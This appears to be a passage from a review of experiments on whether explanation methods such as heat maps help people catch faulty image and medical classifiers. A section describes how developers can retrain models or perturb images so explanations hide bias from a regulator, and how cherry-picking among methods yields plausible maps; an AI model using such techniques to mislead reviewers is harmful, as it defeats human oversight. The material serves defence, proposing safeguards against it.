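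Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning ten predictions from a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

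This is the most encouraging of the four results, but the design favored explanations. Everyone answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, so a second look alone may have helped. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made them more discerning or just more suspicious. Snow is also easy to name and occupies a distinct part of the picture, so it is the kind of shortcut that heat maps reveal best.

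*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later version of the husky-or-wolf task in which a control group saw uninformative explanations. The task measured how well people could predict the classifier's outputs, not whether they would release it. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the outputs, so the benefit of good explanations probably doesn't come from extra attention alone.

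*LIMEtree* (2020) questions the husky explanation. If LIME hides a patch of snow by filling it with the patch's average colour, the patch still looks like snow and the classifier's output may hardly change, so the explanation depends on the fill colour. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but the classifier in this test also recognised chihuahuas and Eskimo dogs, so it wasn't the one the students judged. The 60 extra photographs had already shown, without LIME, that the students' classifier depended on snow.

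### Rating a dog-breed classifier for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) included a classifier that worked properly in their study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They asked 54 people from a university mailing list to act as quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the classifier's label and a heat map. They rated whether the classifier was ready to sell on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

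One of the faulty classifiers had learned from photographs in which every breed had its own background. Beagles stood in front of a canyon, for example, and Great Pyrenees in snow. The testers' photographs had the same backgrounds, so the labels were presumably mostly right and gave no warning. These are the mean ratings for each heat-map method, where SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over many noisy copies of an image:

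| Heat-map method | Sound classifier | Classifier trained with fixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

If the start-up sold every classifier with a mean rating above 3, testers with SmoothGrad maps would have released the sound classifier and stopped the faulty one. Testers with integrated gradients would have stopped the sound classifier, which they rated 2.81 on average, and released the faulty one, which they rated 3.05. That difference is too small to mean much, but a method that leads testers to rate the two classifiers about the same is useless for this decision.

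The other faults, such as a last layer reset to random values, produced visibly wrong labels. Testers firmly rejected those classifiers and mostly gave the labels as their reason. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely on a model's outputs and fail to identify defective models from heat maps. That seems too pessimistic for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, because testers who saw those maps rated the background classifier much lower than the sound one. However, nobody rated the classifiers without heat maps, so some testers may have given lower ratings because they noticed that every beagle appeared with a canyon. The same group's 2022 study included people who saw no explanations, and it found that heat maps made people more doubtful of an unsound classifier but did not lead them to reject it.

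The job is also easier with dog breeds than it would be in a hospital, because many people can tell a beagle from a pug without an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of other experiments on explanation quality, in which people could detect the errors on their own. A release manager with no training in radiology can't check the label "pneumonia" by eye, and may rely on the explanation more than these testers did.

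### Data scientists who lean towards release

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each of 11 data scientists a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and planted faults in the data. Six worked with a model made up of one curve for each input, and the software could draw these curves exactly. The other five used SHAP to explain a different model of similar accuracy.

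The researchers introduced one fault by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at exactly 38. They asked all 11 participants about the relationship between age and income, and 4 identified the problem. Three noticed that two inputs recorded the same information about education. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names. Participants did better on a question that required less chart reading, with 10 of the 11 recognising that the model might not work on current data.

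Kaur and colleagues, who also surveyed 197 data scientists, report that participants were biased towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious. Even participants who saw manipulated, nonsensical explanations showed this bias, though it was weaker among the more experienced. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts, but few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed.

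This problem is different from unfaithfulness, because the researchers found cases of over-trust and misuse with both tools, even though the curves showed the model exactly. The counts are rough because the hands-on study had only 11 participants. However, the questions pointed those participants towards the faulty inputs, which is help that most reviewers don't get.

### Explanations built to please the reader

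Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, examined what happens when someone designs an explanation to fit the reader's expectations. They studied bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go free before trial. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. The students put race and gender at the top of the unacceptable facts, and past jail terms and missed court dates at the top of the relevant ones.

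The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but neither jail terms nor missed court dates. The model was a set of if-then rules, so students could read it directly. They also produced three explanations of the model, written as different rules that gave almost the same outputs as the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

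| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Same output as the model | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds of fact | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the facts students wanted | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

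Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to explain by chance. The students had also been warned that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Their written reasons suggest they mainly looked for race and gender and trusted the model when they didn't find them.

Rules that omit race can closely match the outputs of a model that uses it, because other facts about a defendant correlate with race. The same could happen with the hospital marker. Suppose that in 980 of 1,000 X-rays, the marker and an opacity in the lung are either both present or both absent. An explanation that cites only the opacity will match the output of a classifier that uses only the marker on 98% of the X-rays and be wrong on the other 20. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this kind of agreement "fidelity", which is different from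 faithfulness. A high fidelity figure means little unless the developer measured it on cases where only one of the two features is present.

Six other law students could query the model, for example by asking for its rules for defendants of different races. Only one would have deployed it. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that reviewers do better when they can choose what to ask.

A more recent experiment, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), tested the effect of adding material to explanations rather than leaving facts out. Crowd workers judged a biased model from explanations with three amounts of padding, such as statistics about the model's accuracy. As the title indicates, the padding led workers to support the model more than it deserved. This kind of persuasion is hard to forbid because accuracy statistics are reasonable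 to include in a submission.

### Choosing among methods that disagree

A developer can also get a convincing explanation by trying several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 22 of whom almost always used several methods to explain the same output. Twenty-one had seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of a loan refusal, with a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The data scientist thought the refusal trustworthy with the first explanation but not with the second.

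The team then compared six methods, using loan, criminal-justice, news and photograph data. On 1,449 photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001 on average). LIME and a version of SHAP, which both score larger patches, had a correlation of 0.90. The near-zero correlation may exaggerate how different the maps look, because it depends on the order of thousands of pixels that hardly matter. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same clothing images from different models and found that many looked alike even though their pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

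Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and engineers to choose between pairs of conflicting explanations. In 32% of cases they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which amounts to choosing it for its plausibility. In another 33% they favoured a method for its theory or its publication date. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and only two proposed measuring something like faithfulness.

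Suppose a developer has an unsound model and seven methods, and each method has an independent 30% chance of giving a plausible map. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.7^7 \approx 0.92$$

Real methods aren't independent, as the agreement between LIME and SHAP shows. If the seven behaved like three independent methods, the chance would be about 66%, still more than twice that of a single method. This can happen without dishonesty, because a developer who believes the model is sound may discard six maps as noisy and submit the one that "works".

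Requiring several explanation methods to agree is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Methods can agree just because they make similar calculations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes how to train a model so that its explanations agree more. Such training may have good uses, but agreement that a model was trained to produce is not independent evidence that its explanations are faithful.

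### Altered models and altered images

A developer can also change the model to make its explanations look better. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that further training can drastically change a model's heat maps while barely reducing its accuracy. The effect extended to images outside the training set, and targeting one heat-map method sometimes changed the maps from other methods too. They were concerned that a developer who finds a bias might hide it from a regulator instead of removing it.

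This manipulation also worked on Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM had passed the test in which researchers randomise a network's weights. Passing that test doesn't rule out tampering with the submitted model.

Heo and colleagues exposed the altered maps with a deletion test. Removing pixels in the order of importance given by an altered map harmed the altered model's output less than removing them at random. The original model's map still identified pixels that mattered to the altered model. The altered model was therefore using much the same evidence as before, and the main change was in its explanation.

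Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered the images instead. With changes that people could hardly see, they could give a photograph almost any heat map they chose while keeping the classifier's output nearly constant. Smoothing the calculation behind the explanation made this much harder. Both experiments used everyday photographs. They show that a developer could manipulate explanations, but they don't measure how often this happens.

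### What a reviewer could ask for

A reviewer can ask the developer to name one explanation method, with all its settings, before anyone computes maps for the final model. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate classifiers, one method gives a plausible map for 90% of the sound classifiers and 30% of the unsound ones. A plausible map from that method lowers the risk that a classifier is unsound from 20% to about 8%. If the developer can pick the most plausible map from seven such methods, the risk falls only to about 19%.

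The reviewer should also draw the cases at random. If 30% of an unsound classifier's maps look right, a developer with 500 test images can choose from about 150 good-looking examples, whereas about seven of ten maps drawn at random would look wrong. Faults that show in fewer maps require a larger sample. If a fault is visible in 2% of maps, 50 random maps have a 64% chance of including at least one that shows it, and 150 have a 95% chance. The reviewer should take the images from the original source, since a developer could have altered the copies in the submission.

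Random cases aren't always the most informative. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two text classifiers. The first scored higher than the second on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers who saw explanations for six documents usually picked the second, and they did so more often when an algorithm had chosen the documents to cover many important words than when they were chosen at random. A reviewer could use both kinds of sample, as long as the developer can't adjust the algorithm after seeing the results.

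The reviewer should ask for a faithfulness test on the exact model the developer plans to release, with a random ranking of pixels for comparison. Heo and colleagues' altered maps would have failed such a test. The test won't catch every misleading explanation, because the result depends on how it removes pixels. The reviewer should therefore choose the removal method in advance.

The most useful thing to request may be a deliberately faulty model to use as a control. For the pneumonia classifier, the developer would train a second network of the same design on data in which the hospital marker predicts the label. Readers would judge maps from both networks without knowing which was which. If they rated the faulty one as highly as the other, their approval of the submitted classifier would mean very little. In the dog-breed study, SmoothGrad would have passed this check, but integrated gradients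 would have failed.

The reviewer should choose the planted faults, because a developer could choose ones that are easy to find. A marker in the corner of an image, for example, is much easier to see than a faint blur. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of decoy data and faulty models, which would also make results comparable between products. A method that exposes every planted fault can still miss other kinds of fault.

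These safeguards take considerable work, and some researchers would put that effort elsewhere. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that qualified experts should test and certify a system's performance instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. Reviewers can use the safeguards alongside such testing, but only to find out how much weight an explanation deserves if they receive one anyway.

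None of them solves the problem Kaur and colleagues observed, that people notice a fault and still favour release. A reviewer could counter this by writing down, before seeing any maps, which results would stop the approval. For example, the reviewer might decide that the classifier cannot be approved on the basis of its heat maps if readers rate the faulty control just as highly.

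## What explanations do to clinicians' reliance on wrong advice

A clinician reading an X-ray makes a narrower decision than a release manager, because the clinician decides only whether to accept the classifier's output for one patient. Even a classifier that is sound overall will be wrong about some patients, and an explanation protects them only if it helps the clinician notice the error. Researchers test this by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong, with and without an explanation.

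### Wrong advice on its own

Radiologists often follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the supposed product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

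| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with right advice | Correct grades with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez points out that the error rate was far higher than in products in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences. The table also compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of each drop comes from losing correct advice.

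A smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids that problem because nine readers assessed the same 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, the lack of change among the experts could easily be chance, and experts' readings did change in the mammography experiment.

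Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A heat map is unlikely to help much here, since a classifier that has found no cancer has no suspicious area to mark.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of clinicians' reliance on wrong advice therefore comes from a general habit of deferring to advice, which an explanation has to overcome.

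### Heat maps and boxes

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could do that for mammograms. 92 radiologists each graded both breasts in 15 examinations, and the researchers deliberately made 8 of the 30 suggested grades wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heat map, and a third could open the heat map and a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of a lump. The rest had all the explanations but watched different videos about the strengths or weaknesses of AI.

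Across all the groups, radiologists gave the correct grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected their errors. The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases that offered one, but they opened the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

The null result doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the 92 radiologists were split into seven groups of only about 13 each. The heat maps were also poorly suited to revealing the errors. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by a single grade, and a heat map that correctly marks a lump doesn't show whether the lump should be graded 3 or 4.

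*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the advice they received came from deliberately biased models, such as one that reported pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. Those for the biased models marked areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis, so they could in principle have exposed the errors.

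The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without any advice. Advice from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Advice from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps therefore reduced the loss by about 2 points, which wasn't statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). In the earlier table of four cases, these heat maps count as implausible and at least roughly faithful, so clinicians should have stopped and investigated, but most apparently didn't.

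Physicians given wrong advice about an X-ray do no better with boxes drawn on the image than with a typical X-ray for comparison. In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for about six and wrong for about two. About half saw boxes around the abnormal areas, and the rest saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, a difference too small to show that either was better. They also accepted advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether or not it was right. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

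### Where clinicians look

One possible reason for these results is that clinicians who become suspicious don't turn to the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward. The physicians chose a treatment, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four types of explanation, and then chose again. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't spend more time on any of the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

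*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports the same pattern of attention in a physical simulation. The physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though not always, and a colleague's encouragement could persuade a minority to follow an unsafe one. Their own knowledge of what a dangerous dose looks like protected them to some extent. Gaze is an imperfect measure, since a brief glance may be enough to take in a simple chart, but nothing in the results suggests that the explanations alerted anyone.

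### Written explanations and heat maps compared

The experiment by Kayser and colleagues is the most useful comparison of written explanations with heat maps, because the same participants used both. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays: 20 with advice alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The advice was right 70% of the time, and participants believed they were working with four different models.

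Accuracy over all the X-rays didn't differ significantly among the four conditions, but when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The effect was worst when the text was mostly true. When the advice was wrong but radiologists had rated its explanation relatively correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation.

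A true explanation can easily support a wrong diagnosis. A hazy area low in the lung may be pneumonia or a partial collapse, and an accurate description of the haze makes either diagnosis sound reasonable. The clinician checks the description against the X-ray, finds that it fits, and accepts the diagnosis too.

Explanations helped most when their quality matched that of the advice. When right advice came with a true explanation, or wrong advice with a visibly bad one, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When the quality didn't match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The quality of text explanations affected accuracy less in either direction, because participants tended to agree with the text even when it was bad.

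Participants still ranked the model with written explanations first on average and the model with heat maps last. They also thought the heat-map model was 17% less accurate, although all four models gave advice from the same classifier. A hospital that chose among these models by asking its doctors would probably have picked the one that led them to accept the most errors.

The heat maps were Grad-CAM maps computed from a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so on a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide. This coarseness may have made the maps less convincing than finer ones, which may be why they did less harm than the text explanations. That advantage might not carry over to a product with more convincing maps.

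### Step-by-step text that raised accuracy

An experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, seems to contradict this. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, already an old model by then, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

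Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more than those who saw the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians using the reasoning to spot where the model went wrong.

The group that saw step-by-step reasoning also got better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it didn't. Each case is worth 5 points, so if the other 19 answers were equally good, the extra right answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases on which all the formats were right or all were wrong, and the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They argue that this leaves out the cases where help matters most, and step-by-step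 reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice. With about 25 radiologists in each group, the experiment is too small to show whether the benefit came from the reasoning or from the better advice.

The figures on wrong advice are more telling, because they bear directly on the proposed explanation:

| Format | Radiologists who followed right advice | Radiologists who followed wrong advice |
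|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(Where there is a range, the figure depended on whether the accompanying text was correct. For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top.)

Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than the plain diagnosis did, but it made them somewhat more willing to accept right ones. This benefit is real, but it differs from the one Spitzer and colleagues describe. Their account does hold when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, which led radiologists to accept most of its wrong answers. One reason Spitzer and colleagues suggest is that the list looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

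Radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis or the step-by-step reasoning also accepted far less wrong advice than the mammography readers did. The tasks were very different, and a radiologist who has to type a diagnosis probably thinks about it more than one who picks a grade. Rates of over-reliance are therefore hard to compare across experiments, and it is more useful to compare groups within the same experiment.

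### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, argues that people follow wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort, which they weigh against what they stand to gain. They ran five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify, for example by drawing the route, but not when the explanation was itself laborious to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

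A simple version of the trade-off is that checking is worthwhile if

$$p \times c \times v > k$$

where $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $c$ the chance that a check would reveal it, $v$ the value of catching an error and $k$ the cost of the check. Suppose a clinician thinks one output in ten is wrong, expects a check to catch half of the errors, and treats a caught error as worth 20 minutes of extra reading. Checking is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 minute. An explanation that raises the catch rate from 50% to 80% makes it worth 1.6 minutes. But if the explanation instead convinces the clinician that only one output in fifty is wrong, a check is worth just 12 seconds, and most checks won't happen.

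The maze is a favourable case because a drawn route proves that the answer is right. A heat map saves the clinician from searching the image but doesn't prove the diagnosis, and deciding whether the marked area shows pneumonia takes as much skill as before. Sánchez similarly argues that, across the field, AI has helped most in tasks like finding polyps during a colonoscopy, where the clinician can check a flagged spot by looking at it, and much less in open-ended diagnosis, where checking the advice is nearly as hard as working without it.

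One way to make an X-ray diagnosis easier to check is to show confirmed examples of it. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a design that places four X-rays with the suggested diagnosis, each confirmed by physicians, next to the patient's own. Nothing in this display describes how the classifier works, so the question of faithfulness hardly arises. The clinician simply judges whether the patient's X-ray looks like the others. Sixty-nine physicians, including 25 radiologists, read 12 X-rays each and chose among 14 diagnoses:

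| What the physicians saw | Accuracy where the classifier was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 45% | 24% |
| Advice alone | 64% | 27% |
| Advice and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Advice and similar X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The classifier was right on two-thirds of the X-rays, so overall accuracy was about 55% with similar X-rays and 52% with either advice alone or a heat map. The difference is small, given that each figure in the table has a margin of error of at least 12 points. Solomon and colleagues also report that similar X-rays helped most when physicians had little confidence in their answers. About 30% of these answers were right with similar X-rays, compared with about 15% with advice alone and 10% with heat maps.

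The data in the right-hand column can't establish that wrong advice did no harm, although they seem to show it. Nor can they establish Solomon and colleagues' conclusion that physicians fell back on their own expertise. The classifier's mistakes were real, and they fell on X-rays that physicians mostly misread unaided, so accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who gave up their own wrong diagnosis for the classifier's would count as wrong either way. Conversely, experiments that plant errors in easy cases can exaggerate the harm that real errors would do.

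An Oxford study of ten sonographers, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), likewise found that advice mattered more than its explanation. The sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, with an average error of 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with a model's estimate. Explanations based on similar reference images brought the error to 14.3 days, which wasn't a significant further improvement, and some sonographers did worse with them than without. The average doesn't show this variation, which matters to a hospital because each patient gets one sonographer. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

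Other designs present evidence for more than one answer, so the clinician has to choose between them instead of approving one. The designers of one such system call it "judicial" because it presents explanations for competing diagnoses, much as opposing lawyers present their cases. "Frictional" designs slow clinicians down before the advice can influence them. Both did well in safety tests described in a 2026 review, which this section returns to at the end. Their obvious drawback is the time they take. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, even ordinary explanations raised the average reading time from 36 seconds to between 40 and 43, and participants spent no longer on bad explanations than on good ones.

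Researchers have begun to measure whether readers check the evidence, as well as what they decide. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that a final decision doesn't reveal whether the reader went back to the image, and reports that explanations readers can verify encourage them to do so with chest X-rays. This is promising for designs like the one with similar X-rays, although a reader who looks at the evidence again may still accept wrong advice.

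### What these experiments varied

Almost none of these experiments tested faithfulness. They varied whether clinicians saw an explanation, what form it took, or whether the advice and explanation were correct. In several, the explanation had no connection to any model.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Source of the explanations | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 radiologists | A radiologist drew the heat maps and scored the features | 28% correct; no significant effect of explanations |
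| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat maps linked to biased models | Loss of 9.1 points with heat maps, 11.3 without |
| Boxes or typical X-rays | 220 physicians | Radiologists | 23.6% correct with boxes, 26.1% with typical X-rays |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | The classifier's own heat maps and text | Text alone 6.2 points worse than heat maps |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | GPT-4's text | 30% accepted it with step-by-step reasoning, 25–31% without |
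| Solomon and colleagues | 69 physicians | The classifier's heat maps; X-rays that physicians had labelled | 25–27% correct with any kind of advice, 24% with none |

A heat map drawn by a radiologist is plausible almost by definition. Researchers can use it to study how clinicians react to a convincing picture, but it is neither faithful nor unfaithful, because no computation produced it. Kayser and colleagues used real explanations but varied their correctness, not their faithfulness. Spitzer and colleagues also used real explanations, from GPT-4. They acknowledge evidence that a language model's text may not reflect how it reached its answer, but they didn't test whether GPT-4's did.

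These experiments can't show that faithful explanations would have protected clinicians, or that unfaithful ones caused the errors. The experiments by Jabbour and colleagues came closer than most, since their heat maps pointed to a real fault in the model. The others that came close replaced the explanation with an uninformative one.

### Shuffled and empty explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built a system that uses patient records to recommend insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the factors behind each recommendation, such as recent blood glucose. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases without help, then with the recommendation, and then with the recommendation and its explanation. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01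 and then to 0.89, though the second drop wasn't statistically significant. Their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without help to 7.79 and then 8.49, both significantly higher than without help.

For another 10 cases, He and colleagues secretly shuffled the explanations so that the listed factors no longer matched their stated effects. The system then helped clinicians less and made some perform worse, with the less experienced ones most affected. Clinicians were evidently reading the explanations, and a bad explanation could cancel out the benefit of a good recommendation.

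Experts had removed any shuffled item that might be medically plausible, so the explanations were implausible as well as unfaithful. The study therefore still did not test convincing but unfaithful explanations. Its measure of benefit also combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who kept the right dose but felt less sure of it after reading nonsense would count as having lost some benefit, although becoming less sure is a sensible response.

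He and colleagues had refined the unshuffled explanations with a panel of doctors, who specified medical rules that an explanation should follow, for example that a rise in blood glucose should not count towards a lower dose. Software then adjusted the explanations to fit the rules, which raised the overlap between the ten factors the explanation ranked highest and the ones experts considered most important from 58.6% to 80.6%. The model that chose the doses was left unchanged. If that model did lower the dose when glucose rose, the original explanation could show the fault and the refined one would tend to hide it. He and colleagues present the change as an improvement in correctness, but by the definitions used here it made the explanations more plausible and may have made them less faithful. That makes the clinicians' rising confidence harder to welcome.

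A placebo explanation sounds like a reason but contains no information. In *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019, cited by Kayser and colleagues) gave 30 people food recommendations with a real explanation, a placebo explanation or no explanation. The placebo explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The participants were not clinicians and the stakes were low, but the result suggests that some of the trust explanations produce comes from their mere presence. Experiments on explanations should therefore include a placebo group, which most of the clinician studies above lacked, as well as a group with no explanation.

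The missing experiment would give clinicians the same wrong advice with equally polished explanations from a faithful and an unfaithful method. The faithful method can protect them only if its explanations look different when the output is wrong. The share of wrong outputs that they accept would be

$$s\,a_p + (1-s)\,a_i$$

where $s$ is the share of wrong outputs that come with a plausible explanation, and $a_p$ and $a_i$ are the rates at which clinicians accept wrong outputs with plausible and implausible explanations.

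Suppose an unfaithful method produces a plausible map, one that highlights the lung, for 95% of wrong outputs, and a faithful method does so for 40%. If clinicians accept 70% of the wrong outputs with plausible maps and 30% of those with implausible ones, over-reliance is 68% with the unfaithful method and 46% with the faithful one. But if they accept 65% and 62%, over-reliance is about 65% and 63%, so the faithful method barely reduces it. The small effect of the heat maps in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that practice may be closer to the second case. Developers can estimate $s$, the share of wrong outputs with plausible maps, without clinicians, but a better explanation method won't help much until clinicians learn to treat a strange-looking map as a reason to doubt the output.

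### The 2026 review of 51 studies

The wider literature has mostly asked clinicians how they feel about explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. These are the results from the studies that measured each outcome explicitly:

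| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Higher trust is desirable only if the model is reliable, and most of the 33 studies don't show whether clinicians trusted the correct outputs. Some studies that found better decisions have a similar limitation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in it was correct, so participants who agreed with everything would have been right every time.

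The 23 positive results for decisions also overstate how much explanations help. One of them, cited by Ud Din and colleagues, comes from a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain MRI scans rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad heat maps. But they reached 87.7% with the AI's answer alone, and the further 0.8 points with heat maps were not statistically significant. Comparing explained advice with no AI counts the benefit of the advice as a benefit of the explanation. In the only study that Ud Din and colleagues describe as a live, real-time deployment, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and didn't change their diagnoses.

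The quality of the evidence is generally low. Thirty-three of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight to have a low risk of bias.

The six explicit tests of safety had mixed results. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the model's outputs on cases that the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong. In another, with 28 clinicians and breast images, more detailed explanations led to less accurate diagnoses. A third found no effect, and a fourth found that explanations made clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions. The two positive results came from the frictional and judicial designs, which were built specifically to reduce over-reliance.

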